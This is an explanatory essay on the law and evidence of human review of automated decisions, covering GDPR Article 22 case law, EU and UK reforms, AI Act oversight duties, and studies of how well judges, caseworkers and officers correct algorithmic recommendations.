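The applicant cannot tell from the email which version happened to her. Her best way to find out is to ask the bank for the information it holds about her. According to Rijo, most people discover an automated decision through this right of access.

Another Court of Justice case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, dealt with how much the bank must then tell her. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too low. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at its rating.

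The Court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. It may help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Our bank could write, for example, that her score would have fallen from 12% to 9% if her recorded income had been €400 a month higher. This would be far more useful to her than the model's code, because it would help her discover that the bank had last year's income instead of this year's.

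An organisation can no longer withhold information from a person just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did when OQ wrote to it. It must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the need for secrecy against the person's right to know. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

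In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 in a similar dispute. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit ratings, and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked. Like the Austrian order, the fine was mainly about the duty to explain, so neither case does much to settle when a company may automate the decision.

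In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, this time for breaking Article 22 as well as the GDPR's rules on informing people (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software could suspend drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The fine is the second-largest under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026).

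The Uber case shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive, but it does less to clarify the article's limits. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, no human reviewed the deactivations at all from 2018 to 2022, so the regulator did not have to decide whether a review was good enough. Uber has appealed. Enforcement was also slow. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the fine came four years after the period it covers ended, too late to be much help to a driver who lost his income in 2019.

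### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and several other digital laws, to simplify the rules and make European businesses more competitive. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the Commission insisted it did not intend to weaken any protections.

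The proposal rewrote the start of Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when an organisation may make them. The three existing exceptions became the permitted cases. For contracts, the proposal added that an automated decision could be necessary even if the decision could also be made another way.

The change from a right to a permission attracted a lot of criticism, but by itself it may matter less than it seems, because "you may do this only in three cases" forbids exactly the same things as "you may not do this, except in three cases". The difference is mostly emphasis, but courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously. A person who wants to complain is also in a better position if the law describes the protection as her right.

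The addition about contracts is more important. If "necessary" means that the bank has no reasonable alternative to automation, most lenders will struggle to meet the test, because people approved loans by hand long before scoring models existed. Under the new wording, the option of having a person decide no longer counts against the bank. It is hard to see what "necessary" would still exclude, since a bank always has to decide whether to lend before it signs a loan contract, and it could let the software make that decision. The applicant would keep her right to a human afterwards but could no longer argue that one should have been involved from the start.

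Businesses can reasonably argue that the strict reading makes little sense for small online loans, where customers expect a reply in minutes. Allowing automation only when human review is impossible would also reward companies for not employing reviewers. These arguments support a clear rule for particular products, but the Commission's wording applies to every kind of contract, including employment contracts.

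European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, said the rewrite would weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards. In March 2026 it welcomed signs that the member states disagreed with the Commission. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text seemed to have dropped the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present".

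That was only partly true of the text two months later. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), in its version of 21 May, restores the recital's reference to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, except under specific conditions. But the recital also includes the Commission's point about contracts, that an organisation may automate such a decision even if a human could have taken it. The member states had restored the language of the prohibition but accepted the change that would probably matter more to a loan applicant.

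The member states were due to settle their position on the whole package at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech industry association AAVIT. Their ambassadors discussed another compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026), *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The disputes that delayed agreement were mainly about trade secrets and cookies, so the vote is not good evidence of what governments think about automated decisions.

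Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Rudl expects one in February 2027. In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That draft may change a good deal, because members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package and the political camps were still far apart in early October (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Until an agreed text takes effect, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains the law, and the Court's reading of it as a prohibition still applies.

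## How much must the human do?

A bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "refuse" on every file above the threshold. The Working Party's 2017 guidelines (WP251) rule out avoiding the article "by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes this passage.

A signature shows that a person was present when the decision went out, but not that he would have stopped a wrong one. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and 50 of those recommendations rest on out-of-date income data. A clerk who only signs will approve all 50 of those refusals, the same result as having no clerk. He may even leave those 50 applicants worse off, because if the bank can pass off his signature as a review, they lose the right to contest the refusal under Article 22.

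### Authority, competence, information, time and independence

For human involvement to be real under WP251, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD gives more detail, as does the UK ICO's draft guidance of March 2026.

| | WP251 | AEPD | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has the task of altering the outcome where needed | Has discretion and authority to alter the decision |
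| Competence | Competent to change it | Can evaluate the decision and knows the system's limits | Trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks |
| Information | All relevant data | The system's data, plus relevant context it left out | The data and factors behind the decision |
| Time | Not in the test | Enough for each decision, before it takes effect | Before the decision takes effect; no minimum |
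| Independence | Not in the test | No pressure against disagreeing; checks on the reviewer's own deference | Not listed |

The AEPD illustrates authority with a prisoner who applies for parole. His file includes an algorithm's prediction of whether he will reoffend. The prison officer who handles the case cannot change the prediction or the decision, which a judge makes, so the officer's part does not count as human review.

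Formal authority to overturn decisions means little if reviewers are discouraged from using it. The AEPD mentions employers who have invested in a system and don't want staff to question it, limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and reviewers who suffer for disputing them. If a bank's clerk must justify every approval to his manager but never a refusal, four approvals in 1,000 files is about what one would expect. The ICO could perhaps treat such a clerk as lacking "discretion", but the AEPD's criteria address the problem directly.

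The difference over what information the reviewer should have matters to the loan applicant with the new job. A reviewer who checked only the data behind the score, which don't include that job, would confirm that the bank had entered last year's income correctly and then refuse her. The AEPD wants reviewers to have whatever else they consider necessary for the case, which fits the purpose of human review better. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive, though, so it could still ask for more.

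The AEPD illustrates the problem of time with a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 a minute over eight hours. A loan officer with 200 files and a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is enough to glance at a payslip but not to phone the applicant.

The ICO is more concerned with when the review happens. It must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Occasional spot-checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, took the same view of timing when she announced the 2026 fine on Uber. Xinhua quotes her as saying that a human should have reviewed the deactivations "first".

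None of the three documents requires an expert in the field in every case. For an automated medical diagnosis, the AEPD thinks only a health professional in the relevant specialty can dispute the result properly. For other decisions, basic training and knowledge of how those decisions work in practice may be enough. The ICO's competence test is mostly about understanding the software, and a dermatologist who knows skin disease thoroughly may not know which patients the developers tested the model on. An organisation could meet every test in the table without measuring how many of the model's mistakes its reviewers catch.

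### Uber's risk team

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One of them shows how a review that looks adequate on paper can fail. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols told them to look beyond the software's information before confirming fraud.

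Uber could not show that they had done so. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make the block permanent. The court overturned the lower court's decision on this point, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. Three of the four drivers won. The other lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

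The court expected Uber to provide the evidence, and this mattered a great deal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a human made a decision. A driver in London cannot know what two people in Kraków did with his file, so putting the burden on the company may be the only workable approach. The interview is an imperfect sign of real review, since an officer can study a file carefully without phoning anyone, or phone after deciding.

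The interviewed driver also lost the claim to an explanation. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court held people are entitled to information about a decision's logic only if the decision was solely automated. He thinks this reading is too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

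The Ola case was mostly about access to information, including the "fraud probability score" that the company assigned to its drivers. According to WageIndicator, the court ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

The 2026 fine was based on a complete absence of human review. It is compatible with this ruling because it did not cover permanent deactivations for fraud, which the risk team handled. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, lists only temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and deactivations for low ratings.

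### The British reform

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten the regulation's rule on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

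Under the statutory test in Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The ICO says this is because profiles are often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. It counts human involvement as meaningful when, for example, an HR manager looks at clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness. A loan officer looking at a 12% risk score has a harder job, because she cannot check a probability as easily as an arrival time.

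The larger change is in what follows from the definition. Under the old article, the bank needed an exception before it could let software refuse the applicant. It can now do so by default if it uses ordinary personal data and has a lawful basis for processing them. In return, Article 22C requires the bank to:

- give her information about the decision
- let her make representations about it
- let her obtain human intervention
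- let her contest the decision

The bank cannot rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a new lawful basis made up of pre-approved public-interest purposes.

Article 22B still prohibits software from making a significant decision alone if the decision is based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, religion or ethnicity. There are two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. The second applies if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A lender whose model drew conclusions from payments to a clinic might therefore fall under this stricter rule.

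In the EU, whether a refusal was lawful can depend on whether a clerk's review was meaningful. In the UK, the quality of the review usually determines only whether the applicant gets the four safeguards. British banks usually have no ban to escape, so they have less to gain from a sham review, but they still have some incentive. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the reform is ambiguous and encourages token involvement. It also notes that the right to meaningful information about a decision's logic now applies only to decisions covered by Article 22C. If a clerk's click passes for review, the applicant could therefore lose both her appeal and her explanation.

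Ministers can also change the test. Article 22D lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare human involvement in a given type of case to be meaningful or not. The Act already requires much less of the intelligence services. Their rules on automation don't apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", a condition that would be met even if the official who could have stepped in never opened the file.

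The ICO's criteria are not final either. Its consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected before the end of the year.

### What British organisations report

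The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for the new guidance, cites a government survey of organisations that have adopted AI. Of these, 84% say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking, and only 2% report no oversight. The figures cover AI in general, so they may include proofreading a chatbot's email as well as reviewing a benefit claim. They are also self-reported, and an organisation can check outputs regularly without checking each decision.

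Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, though 10% of large firms did. The ICO suggests the figure is low partly because many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or analytics, and it infers that many of these systems keep some human involvement. In finance, it cites a Bank of England finding that 55% of AI applications involve automated decision-making but only 2% are fully autonomous. The Bank evidently defines automated decision-making more broadly than the law does, since a decision with meaningful human involvement is not legally automated.

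The ICO's inquiry into recruitment is a reason to distrust these labels. The regulator spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, many described their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. The employers volunteered, so they are not a representative sample, though volunteers might be more careful than average. The inquiry is more informative than the 84% figure because the ICO compared what employers called their tools with how they used them.

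### Oversight as a design requirement

Under the GDPR and its British version, the test is what a person did in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts earlier, with the design of the system. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Systems that assess creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, so the bank's model would normally count as high-risk.

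Under Article 14, the system must enable the person overseeing it to understand its capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system, here the bank, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness is a weak requirement, since a person can know about automation bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that a developer and a bank could both meet these duties and still produce a solely automated decision under Article 22. For example, an officer could attend the training, have a button for overriding the model, and accept two hundred recommendations without opening a file. The bank may have met the training and design requirements of Articles 14 and 26, but nobody would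 have reviewed any applicant's case.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

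How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If both tend to accept the machine's match on the same difficult faces, the figure could be close to 10%.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the package that would amend the GDPR. Rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education and border control will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The lawmakers intended to adopt the agreement formally before the original date. For now, borrowers and job applicants must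 rely mainly on the GDPR.

### American approaches

Many jurisdictions outside the EU have proposed or passed restrictions modelled on Article 22, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The United States has no general federal equivalent. Its rules come from courts, states and sector regulators, and vary widely in how much human work they require.

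In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's risk score. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose method the company kept secret.

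The court allowed judges to use such scores, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score may not be the determining factor in a sentence, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings, for example that the method is a trade secret and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

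A judge has more authority and independence than almost any other reviewer. The weak point in *Loomis* was that neither the judge nor the defendant could see how COMPAS weighed its inputs. The rule about independent reasons is also hard to enforce. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can check that. France's 1978 law avoided the problem by forbidding courts to base such decisions even partly on an automated personality profile.

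California comes closer to the European tests. The state's privacy agency has issued rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A business falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is nearly the WP251 test, but again it doesn't require the reviewer to have enough time or independence.

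An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which resembles the EU court's approach to credit scores in the SCHUFA case, but the agency dropped this. Where the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision, but in many cases a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The loan applicant would probably get neither, because California's privacy law exempts most data that federal financial privacy law covers.

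A state could also reduce human involvement on a schedule. For example, an AI in a pilot program could issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The schedule is a sensible way to build up evidence. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with 1% of patients and the physician catches every one. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 patients will include no mistakes, but less than a 1% chance that the first 500 will. A clean record at the end of the second stage would therefore be fairly reassuring, if physicians do notice the mistakes.

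A sample does much less for the individual patient. If a physician checks 20 of a week's 200 prescriptions, there is a one in ten chance that anybody will notice a particular patient's wrong prescription. Under the ICO's draft criteria, neither review after the fact nor sampling would be meaningful involvement, so a British regulator would probably treat prescriptions from the 101st patient onwards as solely automated decisions. Because these decisions use health data, they would also fall under the stricter rule in Article 22B. Acne cream is a reasonable place to try this review schedule, since a wrong choice rarely does lasting harm, but the schedule would be much harder to justify for a drug with dangerous interactions.

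## Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

A reviewer with enough authority, information and time may still fail to correct the model when it is wrong, though the legal tests assume she will. She can follow wrong advice or override correct advice, and fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. If a bank tells its loan officers to trust the model less, they will probably correct more of its mistakes but also overturn more of its good decisions.

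### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

Automation bias can make someone miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or act on advice that other evidence contradicts. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People who had a very reliable but imperfect monitoring program missed more events than people without one, and some followed its recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted them.

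Professionals make these errors too. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan cites a study of London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system. The officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training can reduce automation bias, but Green cites evidence that some bias remains even when people are also explicitly told to verify the output.

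People also reject good advice. Green reviews several experiments in which people discounted accurate recommendations, and American judges often detain defendants whom a risk tool recommends releasing. The net effect of human review depends on how often reviewers override the model and how often they are right when they do.

Suppose a model recommends approving or rejecting each of 1,000 loan applications, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who overrides a wrong recommendation fixes a mistake, while overriding a right one adds a mistake.

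| Overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Final mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 | 140 |

The general rule is:

final mistakes = model's mistakes + overrides × (1 − 2 × share right)

Review reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. An officer who picked files to override at random would be right 10% of the time, so she has to do much better than chance to avoid adding mistakes. The officer in the bottom row corrects 80 of the model's 100 mistakes but introduces 120 new ones, so the bank ends up with 40 more mistakes than it would have had without her.

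If wrongly refusing a loan does twice as much harm as wrongly granting one, the probability of error needed to justify overriding a refusal falls from a half to a third.

Some official guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is a reasonable way to check whether reviewers are reading the files. But a high override rate doesn't show that their review improves decisions. A bank that set its officers a quota of overrides could satisfy a regulator while making its decisions worse.

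### Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on how humans should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight does what they want, and Green argues that most of the evidence suggests it doesn't.

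Green's argument applies even to the stricter tests. American judges already have the authority to override a risk tool, and he cites evidence from several places that they tend to use that authority badly. In some experiments, explaining a model's output made people trust its recommendation more, even when it was wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its errors. An instruction to weigh everything relevant is also hard to follow, because a risk score makes people pay more attention to risk and less to other considerations, often without noticing.

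Green thinks the job itself makes mistakes hard to catch. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". She also warned that people lose skills they no longer practise, so reviewers may become less able to take over the longer they rely on the machine.

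He also objects on political grounds that a promise of human review makes an inaccurate or biased tool look safe enough to use, and leaves someone junior to blame when things go wrong. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two of them. The chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had far more control over its errors than the investigators did.

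The point about blame is convincing, and it would hold even if reviewers were fairly good at their jobs. The claim that review legitimises bad tools depends more on what an agency would do if it had no reviewers. Some agencies would drop the tool, but others would let it run alone, as Michigan did with its benefit fraud software. Officials who override an algorithm badly also wouldn't necessarily do better without it. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they are bad at deciding when to depart from it.

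### Bail judges and a risk tool

The most detailed study of overrides supports much of Green's pessimism, with an important exception. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A tool scored each defendant on facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained or set unaffordable bail for 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

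Bail suits this kind of study because the judges' legal task was narrow. They had to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests, which the researchers call misconduct. A judge who agrees with the tool about who is risky might still override it because she prefers to release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the tool would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants.

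Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which an outcome is known only for people who received a particular decision. The researchers addressed it by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Judges' release rates ranged from about 70% to over 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, extended the line to 100%, and estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the tool would have done at different release rates.

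At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69% did worse than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate among the defendants the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the estimated rate if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would, on average, have been less likely to commit misconduct than those who were released.

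The result depends on extending those lines correctly, but it barely changed when the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society, to allow for the possibility that judges cared mainly about serious crime.

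The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably came from how they used facts that the tool ignored. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

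These judges mostly decided from a short written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore better evidence about quick file reviews, like our loan officer's two hundred cases, than about a judge who questions a defendant at length.

It also can't show whether the judges would have done better or worse without the tool, but a randomised trial can. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai and colleagues (2024) tested another bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. They gave its recommendations to a judge in some cases, chosen at random, and withheld them in the others. They counted a decision as correct if it fitted what the defendant would have done without cash bail. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate.

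The trial doesn't show that the judge was wrong to resist the tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. It also suggested that the tool's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a county puts a very high priority on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. A judge reviewing the tool's advice should ignore it when it is unnecessarily severe. More evidence should come from a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, which *Triage Score* (2026) describes. That trial has records of everything the judges could see when they decided.

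### A hotline with faulty scores

Evidence from child welfare is more encouraging about reviewers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answer calls to a child maltreatment hotline and decide which reports to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score for each case, but some of the scores were wrong. The researchers compared these scores with correct estimates of the risk to see whether staff noticed the errors.

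The staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could not see the correct score, so they must have relied on other information, perhaps what the caller said or the family's records.

This is the clearest evidence here that reviewers can sometimes tell good advice from bad. But it comes from one office, and reviewers who were less likely to follow wrong scores may still have followed many of them. The errors were also easier to notice than some, because a score that is far too low for an alarming phone call looks odd. If a model consistently underestimates the risk in a certain type of family, its scores may never look odd to anyone.

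### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency removed human reviewers from its search for fraudulent benefit claims and left the work to its MiDAS software from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology. A state review of some of the software's findings concluded that 93% were wrong, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. A document published by the Maryland General Assembly gives a larger count of 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone, 85% of them wrongly. The state could add a penalty of four times the amount of the supposed fraud and take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

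Another group of about 28,000 cases had some staff involvement. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. This rate is much lower than 85% or 93%, but still far too high.

The staff may not be responsible for the whole improvement, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and they may have received stronger ones. The comparison could also understate their effect, because it covers only accusations that remained after their review. Suppose the software flags 100 claims and 85 of the accusations are false. If staff throw out 71 of the false accusations and keep all 15 true ones, 14 of the remaining 29 are false, or 48%. The staff's 47.5% error rate could therefore mean that they stopped most of the false accusations, or that they stopped none but received stronger cases. We would need to know how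 many accusations they dismissed to tell which happened.

In explaining the errors, the agency said it had originally averaged people's quarterly wage information in 72% of the reversals. Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with annual income. A clerk who followed the agency's averaging method would have confirmed the accusation however carefully she read the file, so some of those 6,872 errors may have had little to do with automation bias.

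### Human and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around the average, that is a loss of about 2.3 points.

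This is a demanding comparison. Suppose an officer working alone gets 70% of files right, the model gets 85%, and the two together get 80%. The officer has gained 10 points by using the model, but the bank would have done better with the model alone. Results also varied around the average. Combinations tended to beat both partners when the human alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Perhaps someone who is good at a task is also good at judging when to take advice about it.

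The experiments in the meta-analysis are from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, OpenAI's o1-preview model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). One experiment used 76 randomly selected emergency department charts. Hoodline (2026) reports that, with only the information available at triage, the model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in about 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. The gap shrank as more patient information became available. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, so the study probably understates what current models can do.

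Microsoft reported a much larger gap in October 2026 for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to change their minds, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the AI or physician had to ask for each piece of evidence. The system got 83% right. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

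These were simulated cases, and Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, who in a real hospital could consult a specialist. Both studies compared AI with doctors. Neither tested what happens when a doctor has to approve or reject the AI's diagnosis, as a law mandating human review would require.

For a rough estimate, suppose a physician and MAI-DxO diagnose the hard cases separately, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the AI would be right in 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64), and only the physician in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). If the hospital always chose the physician's diagnosis over the AI's, it would lose almost nine correct answers for every one it gained. On the emergency cases, it would lose between four and five. The ratio gets worse if the physician tends to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

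As a model improves, a helpful reviewer can become harmful even if her abilities don't change. Suppose a loan officer catches 80% of a model's mistakes and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct recommendations. If the model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 files, she fixes 80 and adds 45, which reduces the total to 65. If a better model makes only 20 mistakes, she fixes 16 and adds 49, which raises the total to 53. Her overrides add more mistakes than they fix once the model's error rate falls below about 6%, so a bank that cares only about accuracy should stop asking for them at that point.

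Still, a reviewer can check an answer without being better than the AI at producing it, if she has a separate way to test it. In an example from Michigan Public, the AI flagged a patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, as a possible explanation for the symptoms. A doctor who had overlooked this could look up the history and examine the heart. Green argues that it is harder to evaluate a prediction than to make one, and for bail and loans he is probably right. A judge has no test that shows whether a defendant will come to court. A loan officer can verify an applicant's income and job, but not the 12%.

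As models improve, the case for expert validation therefore weakens fastest where the expert can only compare the model's judgement with her own. It increasingly makes sense to ask her whether the facts are right and whether a test confirms the answer, rather than whether she would have made the same decision.

### When review adds value

Reviewers are most useful when they have relevant information that the model lacks. The best bail judges fit this pattern. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which AI predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses only when the radiologists had contextual information about the patient. In our loan example, it means sending the officer files in which the recorded income is old or the applicant reports a new job. The model will be wrong more often on those files, so an override is more likely to be right.

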